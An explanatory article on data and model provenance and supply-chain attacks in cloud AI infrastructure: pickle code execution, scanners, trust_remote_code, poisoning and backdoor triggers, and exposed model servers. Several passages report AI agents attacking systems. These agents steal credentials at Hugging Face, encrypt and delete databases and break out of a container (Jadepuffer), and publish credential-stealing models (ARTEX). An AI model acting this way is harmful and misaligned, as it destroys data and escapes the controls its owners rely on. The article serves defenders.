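# Data and model provenance in cloud AI infrastructure: supply-chain attacks and the controls against them

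## What is the AI supply chain in the cloud, and what is provenance?

The AI supply chain is everything made by others that goes into an AI system: data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and services. An organisation that runs a chatbot or a document classifier has usually made only a small part of it. The rest comes from research laboratories, data vendors, volunteer programmers and a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that rents out computers and storage over the internet. Provenance is the record of where a component came from and how it was produced. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares it to the record of ownership that an art historian traces for a painting.

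Published guides divide the chain in different ways. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, divides it into data, model, application and infrastructure. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, an Australian government guide co-signed by seven foreign agencies, including New Zealand's NCSC, lists third-party services separately. The exact divisions matter little, because a weakness in one part can spread to the others. With so many parties involved, it is often unclear who is responsible for that weakness.

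### One model's route into production

Suppose an insurer wants a model that reads claims letters and flags likely fraud. (The insurer is invented, but its route is an ordinary one.)

It starts with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model does. The insurer gets them from a model hub, a public site where people publish models and datasets. The main one is Hugging Face, which reports that by the end of 2025 it had 13 million users and more than two million public models and half a million public datasets (Hugging Face, 2026). The model's maker is probably a large laboratory with which the insurer has no contract, and quite possibly a Chinese one. Lambert and Brand (2026), who follow about 1,500 mainline open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

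Any member of the laboratory's Hugging Face organisation with the "write" role can change the model, because that role covers all of the organisation's repositories (Hugging Face, *Access control in organizations*). A thief with that member's access token can do the same. The change could reach the insurer unannounced, because a download fetches the latest version on the main branch by default (Hugging Face, *Hub Python Library documentation*). The insurer can instead pin the model, which means requesting one exact version by its hash or commit rather than by its name. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) classes the failure to pin a version as a defect in its own right, because the weights behind a name can change without notice. Without pinning, the insurer is trusting that the account belongs to the laboratory and that nobody has broken into it since.

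Next the insurer buys a set of old claims letters, each labeled "honest" or "fraudulent". A vendor collected the letters and either paid people to label them or used a program. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), points out that people can mislabel on purpose and programs can have bugs. The insurer has only the vendor's word for where the letters came from.

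The training data is stored in a bucket, a named storage area in the cloud, where anyone with write permission can alter it. Programs can have this permission too, because a program in the cloud acts through a service account, an identity with its own permissions. An administrator can in principle keep the list of permissions short, but such settings are "almost impossible to get right and keep right", according to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a graded standard for how trustworthy a build and its provenance are. SLSA cites the attack on Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, in which an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the bucket from which Codecov's users downloaded directly.

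The next step is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The job runs on rented processors, under a service account that can read the letters and write the new weights back to storage. It also runs a lot of third-party code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) counted 4,664 direct dependencies in a reference set of AI software, which resolved to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. That set covers everything from data collection to serving, so the insurer would use only part of it, but even a small part is more than its staff could read. A maintainer of any package the job uses can change what the job executes the next time it installs an update. Long training jobs also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far. The Coalition for Secure AI describes how an insider with access to them could alter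 a recent one and force a restart, so that training continues from the altered weights.

To deploy the model, the insurer packs the weights, the program that runs them and the necessary libraries into a container, a bundle that runs the same way on different machines. The container's bottom layer is usually a ready-made image from another publisher. The insurer also enters the model in a model registry, a catalogue of the versions its staff have tested and approved. Anyone who can write to the registry or the container store can swap one version for another, so the insurer is only assuming that the version in service is the one its staff approved.

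Finally, the cloud provider runs the container behind an endpoint, a network address where the insurer's applications send letters and receive answers. The machines may serve several tenants (customers of the cloud platform) at once, and the provider should isolate each tenant's resources from the others'. The guide from New Zealand's NCSC and its partners lists resources shared with other tenants as one way a provider's weaknesses can reach its customers. The insurer cannot inspect that isolation itself, so it relies on the provider's assurances and on drivers and firmware it will never see.

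### What an attacker may want

An attacker who compromises this chain may want to run code on the insurer's machines, steal credentials or data, or change how the model behaves.

Running code is the most familiar of these aims. Some model file formats, of which Python's pickle is the best known, can execute instructions when a program opens the file. Packages can also carry malicious code. In 2024, according to New Zealand's NCSC guide, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency. Theft often follows, because code that runs inside a training job can usually do whatever the job's service account can do, which for the insurer includes reading every claims letter in the bucket.

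An attacker can change a model's behaviour in ways its owner does not want by altering its training data or weights, which is called poisoning. The alteration may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the fraud model might work perfectly in every test but still accept any letter that contains a certain odd phrase. The attack does not run an unfamiliar program or open an unusual network connection, which are the signs ordinary security tools look for.

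In an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, code execution led to theft. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset processing and ran code on one of its machines. The intruder then collected cloud credentials, moved through several internal clusters over a weekend and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent, and OpenAI later said that one of its models was responsible, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. However, an intruder who steals a credential with write access to a popular model can change the model's behaviour without another break-in.

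### Hash, signature, attestation, provenance

The defences against all this rest on a few simple devices.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. Changing any byte of the file changes the hash. If the insurer records the model's hash when it tests the model, it can compute the hash again at deployment and compare the two.

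A digital signature is a value showing that the holder of a particular key approved particular content. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, which here means any fixed piece of data, such as a file, dataset or container. "Our training system produced the file with this hash" and "Our test team ran these evaluations on this file" could both be attestations.

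SLSA defines provenance as a description of which entity built an artifact, what process it used and what the inputs were. A provenance record does not have to be signed, but at SLSA's lowest level an unsigned record is "trivial to bypass or forge". Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish provenance from a bill of materials and from lineage. A bill of materials lists what is in an artifact, while signed provenance also records how it was made. Lineage, the term machine-learning engineers use, covers the transformations a dataset went through before training. Provenance also covers the infrastructure and the signatures.

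### Four questions that people confuse

Whether a file is unchanged, who published it, how it was made, and whether it is safe are separate questions, but it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to the next.

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the reference value. New Zealand's NCSC guide states that these checks verify a dataset against its source but miss anything that happened before publication. If someone poisoned the claims letters while the vendor still had them, the insurer's copy will still match the vendor's hash. A hash also does not identify who created it, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash published beside it can make the two match.

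A signature ties the file to whoever holds the key, but it doesn't show how the file was made. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the publisher of a model, the identity that uploads it to a hub, from the trainer, the identity that started the training job. The two may be different people who do not fully trust each other. Even with a valid signature from the laboratory's uploader, the insurer would not know which data went into the model, or whether someone swapped the weights between training and upload. Ordinary software has the same gap. SLSA gives the example of The Great Suspender, a browser extension that an attacker published from code that did not match its expected source.

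Provenance would have exposed that mismatch, but it cannot certify that the result is harmless. *Generating provenance statements*, from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, warns that established provenance does not guarantee a package is free of malicious code. In May 2026, attackers took over a legitimate release process and published 84 malicious package artifacts with valid provenance (SLSA, 2026). A producer may also intend harm from the start. SpySheriff, which its makers sold as protection against spyware, was itself malicious, and an accurate record of how they built it would not have made it safer to install.

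The inference fails in the other direction too: an unsigned file of unknown origin may be perfectly harmless.

The weaker questions still matter, mainly because a safety test covers only one particular file. Integrity means that a file has not changed since a stated moment. Without it, the insurer cannot apply its careful evaluation in March to the model it runs in June. Provenance is also useful after something goes wrong. If the vendor admits next year that one batch of letters was poisoned, the insurer needs a record of which models it trained on that batch, or it will have to suspect all of them.

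### What is different about AI

Much of this carries over from ordinary software. A model file is as easy to hash as any other file, but it is difficult to determine whether the model is safe.

A programmer can read source code, and a specialist can often work out what a compiled program does by taking it apart. But a model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, is 16 gigabytes of numbers, and no reviewer can read through them and find the ones that make it ignore a fraudulent letter. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that people can understand a model's behaviour only partially, by watching what it does with a small fraction of all possible inputs. Such testing is likely to miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger. Training data is readable, but there is usually too much of it to review after every change, and a dataset's contents often shift through cleaning and copying without a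 new version number.

Ordinary software has another safeguard, the reproducible build. SLSA defines a build as reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output. Independent parties can then rebuild a program from its source and compare the result with the original. If someone tampered with the original build, the copies will differ, and the parties can see this without understanding the program.

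Training rarely works like that. It often consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, spread over several systems and specialised hardware, and some training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a job that is already running. It is also expensive to repeat. A few developers publish what others would need to repeat it. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, releases training data, intermediate checkpoints and data mixes along with its weights so that other researchers can reproduce its work. This helps show what went into a model, although reproducing the model bit for bit is a stricter requirement. The guide from New Zealand's NCSC recommends reproducible builds for models, with a checksum on the result. This might be feasible with effort for the insurer's fine-tuning run, but for the underlying model it would mean repeating the laboratory's training,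 which almost no user could do.

Researchers disagree about how much of the older toolkit still works for AI. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* opens by stating that reproducible builds, version numbering and signed attestations "do not transfer to AI systems". Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google see "no need to reinvent the wheel" and describe the company's work on signed provenance for its own models. The first claim looks too strong, since a signature works on any file. But Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that the higher SLSA levels are particularly hard to reach for models, because training takes so long and is difficult to isolate from outside interference. An AI developer can therefore sign a model quite easily, but outsiders are much less able to check the developer's account of how it was trained.

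## How exposed is AI infrastructure in the cloud?

A record of a model's origin is little help if an attacker can get into the machine that runs it. Analysts who call cloud AI exposed point out that these machines run a lot of third-party software with known flaws, and that the identities attached to them often have more permissions than they need. They also note that many model servers accept requests from anyone on the internet, and that organisations frequently don't know which components they use, so they can't tell what to fix.

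There is evidence for each complaint, but it is uneven. The most quoted numbers come from companies that sell security products, and those companies count different things.

### Seventy per cent against fifty

Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* found that 70% of cloud workloads with AI software installed had a critical vulnerability, compared with 50% of workloads without it. A workload is a unit of running software, such as a virtual machine or a container. A vulnerability is a known flaw that an attacker could use, and "critical" is the highest severity rating.

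Tenable sells software that finds such flaws. Its data came from enterprise clients' active workloads on Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Daily Guardian's *Cloud AI Workloads Found Critically Vulnerable*. These clients are not a random sample of companies that run AI. They may be more careful than average, or they may have bought the software because they had a problem, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

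The twenty-point gap is large, but it could arise entirely from AI workloads having more packages, so it does not show that AI software is worse maintained than other software. A workload with more packages is more likely to count as vulnerable, because one critical flaw is enough. Suppose that every package has the same small probability *p* of carrying an unfixed critical flaw, and that flaws occur independently. A workload with *n* packages is then clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If ordinary workloads have 100 packages each and half of these workloads are clean, *p* is about 0.7%. At the same *p*, AI workloads would need about 174 packages each, or 74% more, for only 30% to be clean, because ln 0.3 / ln 0.5 ≈ 1.74.

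The 174 is not exact, because flaws are not independent. Packages that arrive in the same container image tend to go out of date together. But *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* counted thousands of packages, which makes it plausible that AI workloads carry more software than most. A fairer test than the 70/50 figure would compare workloads of similar size, age and purpose.

Tenable's press release *Research Reveals Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* (2025) reports that 30% of AI workloads had the same critical flaw in curl, a general data-transfer program that is not specific to AI. The flaw was still unpatched more than a year after it became public, according to Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?*. This looks like ordinary neglect, which supports the more mundane explanation. But without the curl figure for workloads that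 have no AI software, it is impossible to tell whether curl contributes to the gap at all.

The cause may not matter much to an organisation running such a machine, because more software does mean more possible ways in, but it does affect the remedy. If the amount of software explains the gap, removing packages that a job doesn't need would help more than any tool made specifically for AI.

*Cloud AI workloads exposing enterprises to risk* (Bushell-Embling, 2025) reported the same figures of 70 and 50 in July 2025, from a later Tenable study. That study used data from October 2024 through March 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Tenable Finds AI Workloads Driving New Cloud Security Challenges*. The later figures only weakly confirm the earlier ones, because both sets of data came from Tenable and the two periods overlap by two months.

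### Workloads, organisations and break-ins

Tenable's newer figures are percentages of organisations. Its February press release, *Research Reveals Growing AI Exposure Gap Fueled by Supply Chain Risks* (2026), reports that 86% host third-party packages with critical vulnerabilities, 13% have deployed packages with a known history of compromise, and 18% have given AI services administrative permissions that they rarely audit. The data covers April to October 2025, with the AI findings extended to December. The release does not give the number of organisations studied.

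The rise from 70% to 86% doesn't show a deterioration, because the two figures can't be compared. An organisation counts as affected if it has at least one flawed package anywhere in its cloud, so large organisations will nearly always count. If a company has 100 workloads, each with a 2% chance of containing a flawed package, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The 86% figure is therefore compatible with either a tiny or a very large share of workloads being affected. It also covers third-party packages in general, including those unrelated to AI.

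A company's own documents can also use different denominators for the same figure. Tenable's 2025 press release states that 77% of organisations had an overprivileged default account in notebooks on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building models. Tenable's page for the report gives the figure as 77% of organisations *that had set up Vertex AI notebooks*, a much smaller group.

The 18% in Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) covers only organisations with roles that Amazon's AI services can assume and that carry excessive permissions rated critical or high. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. These excessive permissions are a weakness, but the figure does not show that anybody has exploited them.

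The 13% counts organisations that installed a package with a history of compromise, meaning that someone once published a malicious version of it. An organisation could count even if it installed a clean version before or afterwards, so the figure doesn't measure how many organisations attackers have breached. Similarly, Tenable reports that 82% of organisations run workloads with "known, exploited, critical vulnerabilities". Attackers have exploited those flaws somewhere, but not necessarily on these organisations' machines. A flawed library may never let anyone in if the application never calls it and the machine accepts no outside connections.

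Two of the less well-known statistics, both from the 2025 release, may be the most relevant to model integrity. Among organisations using Bedrock, Amazon's service for running and customising models, 14% did not explicitly block public access to at least one bucket of training data, and 5% had at least one bucket with overly permissive settings. A bucket without an explicit block is not necessarily public, so 14% is probably too high an estimate of the share of organisations whose data outsiders could reach. But an outsider who can write to such a bucket can poison the training data without exploiting any software flaw.

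### Model servers left open

Anyone can look for open model servers from outside, without being a customer of the organisation that runs them, so university researchers have produced their own figures.

Three programs come up repeatedly: Ollama, which runs open-weight models on a single machine; vLLM, which serves them to many users at once; and Ray, which spreads AI jobs over a cluster of machines. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) argues that their exposure is a predictable result of their design. Ollama by default accepts connections only from its own machine, but its documented setup for several users makes it listen on every network interface. Ray's dashboard, which controls the cluster, has no login because its developers expect the operator to put a firewall around the whole cluster, and without that firewall nothing else keeps strangers out.

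To count such servers, researchers usually start with a search engine for machines, such as FOFA, Shodan or Censys. These services continually connect to internet addresses and index the replies. Researchers then search the index for a program's fingerprint, such as Ollama's default port number together with the phrase "Ollama is running". *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this through FOFA for 15 programs, then sent requests to a random sample of each program's servers. *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also used search engines, but checked that each address still replied and merged entries that shared an address on the same platform. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, followed Ollama servers for 293 days. The largest figure for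 Ray comes from *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), for which Lumelsky and Elbaz of the security company Oligo used Shodan.

| Source | What was counted | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | FOFA records, April 2025 | 320,102 services, including 155,423 Ollama, 6,077 vLLM and 365 Ray Serve |
| Liu and colleagues | Live addresses on 16 platforms, published April 2026 | 71,249 |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama hosts seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
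| Lumelsky and Elbaz | Exposed Ray servers, November 2025 | More than 230,000 |

The drop from 320,102 to 71,249 does not mean that operators fixed three-quarters of the problem, because the two academic teams covered different platforms and raw search records can count the same machine many times. Hou and colleagues found that 6,206 "instances" under one domain came from two addresses. Their total also includes about 29,000 servers running Jupyter Notebook or FastAPI, which are general programming tools that may not be serving a language model.

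The Ray figures differ by a factor of about 600, which growth over seven months can hardly explain. Hou and colleagues searched for Ray Serve, the part of Ray that serves models, by its page title and port. Lumelsky and Elbaz searched for Ray dashboards. They acknowledge that some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and they confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised. The 230,000 is best read as an upper limit from one search.

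A reachable server may still require a password, and most of those that didn't in Hou and colleagues' study ran Ollama. In their test sample, 309 of 384 Ollama servers (80%) responded to requests without a login, compared with 10 of 362 vLLM servers and 1 of 188 Ray Serve servers. Applied to the full counts, those rates imply that roughly 125,000 Ollama servers would respond without a login, but only about 170 vLLM servers would.

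Liu and colleagues object that a response alone is not enough to show that a function is exploitable, because a server can return the code for success along with an error message. They counted a function as exploitable only if the reply contained valid content, with a few exceptions for commands that normally return nothing. By this measure, 75% of responsive targets still allowed interaction without a login. That figure excludes those of the 71,249 addresses that did not respond to the tests. They also worked out how an outsider could list the models on an Ollama server, delete one and create a forged one. Users would then get answers from the forgery even if their organisation had checked the original model's hash and signature.

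It is unclear how much of this exposed infrastructure is in the cloud and how much is on hobbyists' computers. SentinelLABS places 32% of Ollama hosts on the largest cloud platforms and the same share on telecom and residential networks. In *Ollama Drama*, Censys found more than half of the open Ollama hosts in a single Amazon network, but warns that some may be honeypots run by Amazon.

These servers also come and go quickly. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the hosts in its data only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes even faster turnover among servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Of 464 servers confirmed in a July 2026 scan, 41.6% were gone 72 hours later. The size of the persistent core is more useful to an attacker than the cumulative total, and probably to a defender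 too.

### Who is attacking, and what they have done

Most people who probe open model servers seem to want free use of the model. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026), written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, part of a security training organisation, describes a decoy server. People looking for models to use kept sending it the question in the title. *Scanning for AI*, from the AI agent security vendor Zenity Labs, reports tens of thousands of probes between February and June 2026. The probes checked whether a server was running and which models it had, and carried no attack code.

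Hammouchi and Lenzini, at the University of Luxembourg, ran a decoy that imitates AI services without running any model. Three sources used a feature for testing connections to tools to send it a program built to steal cloud credentials. This is independent evidence of attempted theft, but a decoy cannot show how often such attempts succeed on real systems.

The clearest evidence that attackers have taken over real machines is ShadowRay, Oligo's name for the attacks on Ray clusters that it disclosed in March 2024. Users submit jobs to Ray through an interface, and on an exposed cluster anyone can submit one. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, attackers used thousands of exposed servers to mine cryptocurrency, steal secrets and copy data from live AI workloads.

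Different attackers ran a second campaign in November 2025. They first submitted harmless jobs that contacted an outside address, which showed them which clusters would run their jobs. Then they used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster. To avoid notice, they kept their processor use to about 60% and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. The researchers could read the malicious jobs in the victims' dashboards and found one remote-control connection that had been open for 22 hours. They did not publish a count of victims.

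The flaw behind both campaigns is listed in the US government's vulnerability database, but no version of Ray fixes it. Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a flaw, because they tell users to keep clusters on a strictly controlled network. The software works as its designers intended, but the people who deploy it often ignore this requirement for using it safely. The attackers mainly wanted computing power, but the same access could let them alter model weights and training data.

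In July 2026, Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, gave the name Jadepuffer to an attacker that it believes was an AI agent, though this is uncertain. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker entered through Langflow, a tool for building applications around language models, using a flaw that lets anyone run code without logging in. It collected credentials there and then attacked a separate production server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the originals and then deleted whole databases. It never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom could not have restored the entries. The main evidence that no human was typing is the attacker's speed. After one failed login, it carried out a correct fix in several steps within 31 seconds.

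The attacker then returned to the same Langflow server with a new program, ENCFORGE. Clark (2026) found in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types, including the main formats for model weights and training data. Its help text also uses AI formats as examples, so the targeting was probably deliberate. When the first attempt to download ENCFORGE failed, the agent rewrote its scripts until it broke out of the container and started encryption on the underlying machine.

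The evidence shows that somebody has built ransomware for AI files and tried to run it. Sysdig's own account does not establish that the attackers destroyed a trained model, although Cybersecurity Law Report's *Protecting the AI Supply Chain From a Growing Wave of Attacks* states that they did. The attacker's last script counted the encrypted files, but Clark does not publish the result. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that Sysdig disclosed a single session and did not name a victim. The Langflow server may have been a decoy. Clark mentions text "planted" for the attacker to read and a file written "inside the jail", and the server was still open to the same flaw after Sysdig had published its first report.

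Clark also estimates that rebuilding a trained model costs $75,000 to $500,000, and calls a model the one thing an organisation can't simply restore. That is true only if nobody kept a copy of the weights, and Sysdig itself advises keeping offline snapshots of them.

Oligo, Sysdig, Tenable and SentinelOne, the parent of SentinelLABS, all sell the kind of protection their reports recommend. That is a reason to check their totals carefully, but not to dismiss the attacks. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the Langflow flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to The Hacker News. There is good independent evidence of how many servers are open and what strangers send to decoys, but much less of how many organisations have lost data or had a model altered.

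### Why organisations cannot trace their components

An organisation needs a list of what it runs to tell whether it is exposed, and many do not have one. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 14 of 18 respondents (78%) from 13 organisations said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 55% to 91%, and these respondents were people connected to a workshop on the subject. The organisations involved included security vendors such as Cisco and Fortinet.

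Plexal and GCSCC describe "grey zones", places in the chain where control is split or nobody is clearly responsible. A model offered as an online service is one example. The customer sends and receives text but can't see the training data, the infrastructure or any updates. Not having to deal with these layers makes the service convenient, but it also leaves the customer unable to trace them.

Other grey zones are inside the organisation. Automated build systems fetch packages and scripts from public registries, often without anyone starting the update, and different teams or vendors may maintain different stages of the build. Errors in outsourced labelling are hard to trace to their source once a model has trained on them. Employees also use AI tools that their security team doesn't know about, so they won't appear in any inventory.

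An organisation could fix some of this by keeping better records, but it has less power over its suppliers. Workshop participants complained that they could not see third parties' security practices and that there were few metrics or standards a provider could use to demonstrate them. In the same survey, 28% of respondents, or five people, said their organisation had changed vendors over problems with trust or compliance.

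## How can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

A model saved as a pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can run code as it loads. Newer formats that store only numbers remove this danger. But a model usually comes with other files, and any configuration, Python code or chat template among them can also give an attacker a way in.

### What Python does with a pickle file

A model in a running program consists of many connected objects, such as layers, settings and tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold the weights). To save the model, the program has to turn all of this into a string of bytes, from which another program can later rebuild the objects. A pickle file contains the steps for rebuilding them. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe the process:

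1. When a program saves an object, Python can record a function and some arguments. Calling that function with those arguments will recreate the object. For a tensor, it might be a function that reads weights from a named file.
2. Python writes these records as a sequence of short instructions called opcodes. Some create simple values such as "false", some import a function by name, and others call the function just imported.
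3. When someone loads the file, Python carries out the opcodes in order and returns the finished object.

The format doesn't restrict which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs operating-system commands. Python will import and call it just as it would a function for reading weights. This happens before anyone sends the model a prompt. The remaining opcodes can still rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Researchers have publicised the problem since 2011.

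The attacker's code then has all the permissions of the job that loaded the file. Researchers have found malicious pickles on Hugging Face that collected details of the machine, stole credentials or opened a connection through which the attacker could run commands.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file holds the tensors and a description of where each one begins and ends. The loader reads the description and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no opcode for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't use one to run code. Someone could still find a bug in the loader, although independent auditors have reviewed it, and the weights may still be poisoned.

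### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues counted pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, did a similar count the next year and got a much lower figure. Both teams defined "popular" as having at least about 1,000 downloads a month.

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Popular repositories examined | 16,661 | 10,023 |
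| When their owners created them | Any time up to March 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| How the team recognised pickle | File extension | File extension, then Hugging Face's scan result or the team's own check |
| Repositories containing pickle | 44.9% | 9.3% (929) |

Kellas and colleagues counted everything that was popular at the time, including models that were already several years old, while Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories. A model from 2022 that people still download every day would appear in the first sample but not the second. The two counts therefore don't show that the use of pickle fell by four-fifths in a year.

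The difference in how the two teams recognised pickle matters less. Qin and colleagues found 10,125 files with suspicious extensions and ruled out 580 of them. Even if each of those 580 had been the only suspicious file in its repository, counting by extension alone would have raised their share to only about 15%. This is a rough check, because the teams may have used different lists of extensions. Most likely, most publishers of new models have moved away from pickle, while many older pickle models remain in use.

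Repositories containing pickle files had about 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. About 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so the people downloading them may never have opened the pickle file. The other 400 million are more worrying because they were from repositories that had only pickle.

### Restricting what a pickle may call

Developers can load these older models more safely by letting pickle call only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the library in which most developers build models, has a "weights-only" mode that does this by default since version 2.6. A file that names any other function fails to load.

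PyTorch's weights-only mode, which allows only the functions on a set list, also blocks some harmless files. Kellas and colleagues compared that list with the functions named in 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that was not on the list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month, so their users had a strong incentive to get around the restriction, and some library maintainers bypassed it for them. Flair, a text-analysis library, turns the weights-only mode off so that its own models will load. A Flair user may therefore have a recent version of PyTorch, with its safe default, and still get an unrestricted load.

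PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, uses a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It reads the library's source code in advance, works out which functions that library's models need, and blocks the rest. In a test, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues point out that 36 of the 51 harmless models that failed to load were from one family, the YOLO image-recognition models. An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions, although this is much harder than naming a dangerous one.

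### What scanners catch

A scanner examines a file without loading it. It usually reads the opcodes, lists the functions the file would import, and compares them with a list of forbidden or suspicious ones. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays their results beside each file. Scanners are good at catching crude attacks, in which a file openly names a function known to be dangerous.

A list of forbidden functions is never complete, because Python and its libraries contain a huge number of functions and an attacker needs only one harmful one that the list omits. A harmless-looking function may also call a forbidden one indirectly. Kellas and colleagues demonstrated both weaknesses by building two backdoored models that got past two leading scanners.

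The scanner also has to find the pickle. Machine-learning libraries accept pickles packed inside various kinds of archive, and a scanner that unpacks a file differently from the library may miss the part the library will run. Heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that went unflagged, and one of the hub's scanners apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle. Qin and colleagues also found that a rarely used pickle feature can prevent some scanners from identifying which function a file will call.

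Making the list longer causes more false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions. PickleScan, one of the scanners on Hugging Face, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in Qin and colleagues' test. The hub's own labels look no better. Of 8,859 popular pickle files with a scan result, 2,998 were labeled "caution", and users who see a warning on a third of all files will probably learn to ignore it. Another 21 files were labeled "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues counted all of them as harmless.

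The number of flagged models is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks there are. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI, a security company that scans the hub in partnership with Hugging Face, had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, out of more than four million. At most 1.3% of the models were flagged, and an unknown but possibly large share of the flags were false alarms.

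Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tracks what each opcode would do without running the dangerous ones, then classifies a function by both its name and how the file uses it. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. These results are excellent, but the team assembled the test set itself and included a type of attack it had discovered. Attackers have also not yet had time to design files to evade DITTO.

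### Python code that comes with the model

A safetensors file holds a model's weights, which are numbers, but not the calculations that use them. For well-known designs, Hugging Face's model-loading library, Transformers, already contains the code for those calculations. For a new design, the publisher can include Python files in the repository and name them in the model's configuration file. Transformers runs those files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. Doing so means running a stranger's code, whatever format the weights are in.

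In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing models that exploited this option (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). On 24 November a new account uploaded what looked like a small Llama model. Its configuration file pointed to Python code that collected passwords and access keys from the machine, including the token that identifies a service account in Kubernetes, a common system for running containers. The code then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that blocks connections to unfamiliar addresses might well have allowed this upload, because connections to Hugging Face are normal for a machine that loads models.

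The same repository contained two malicious pickle files and a chat template designed to break out of the software that processes it. On an up-to-date machine with default settings, all three methods should have failed. Transformers does not run a repository's Python code unless the user allows it, PyTorch's weights-only mode blocks the pickles, and transformers processes templates in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the system. Some other model servers process templates without a sandbox, so the template attack could have worked there.

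The agent tested its model on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, and so published its API key and database password. JFrog concluded from the leaked data that the agent was ARTEX, an AI system for carrying out attacks, and that it was running on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Five hours later the same account published a second model that contained only the code and no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. The hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

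Some attackers rely on users to run a malicious script instead of using the library. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI release and contained a Python script that downloaded password-stealing software when users ran it.

### When the safe setting fails

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is good advice, but the setting protects users only if the library enforces it everywhere. In 2026, researchers found bugs in two of Hugging Face's own libraries that allowed a model to run outside code even when the setting was off.

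The bug in transformers is catalogued as CVE-2026-4372. According to *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026), the library copied values from a model's configuration file straight into its own internal settings, including private ones that outside files should not have been able to change. One of these settings chose the code for a key part of the model's calculations, and it could point to a repository on the hub. An attacker could therefore publish a model whose configuration file pointed to malicious code, and transformers would download and run that code during an ordinary load. The user would see no warning, even with `trust_remote_code` off.

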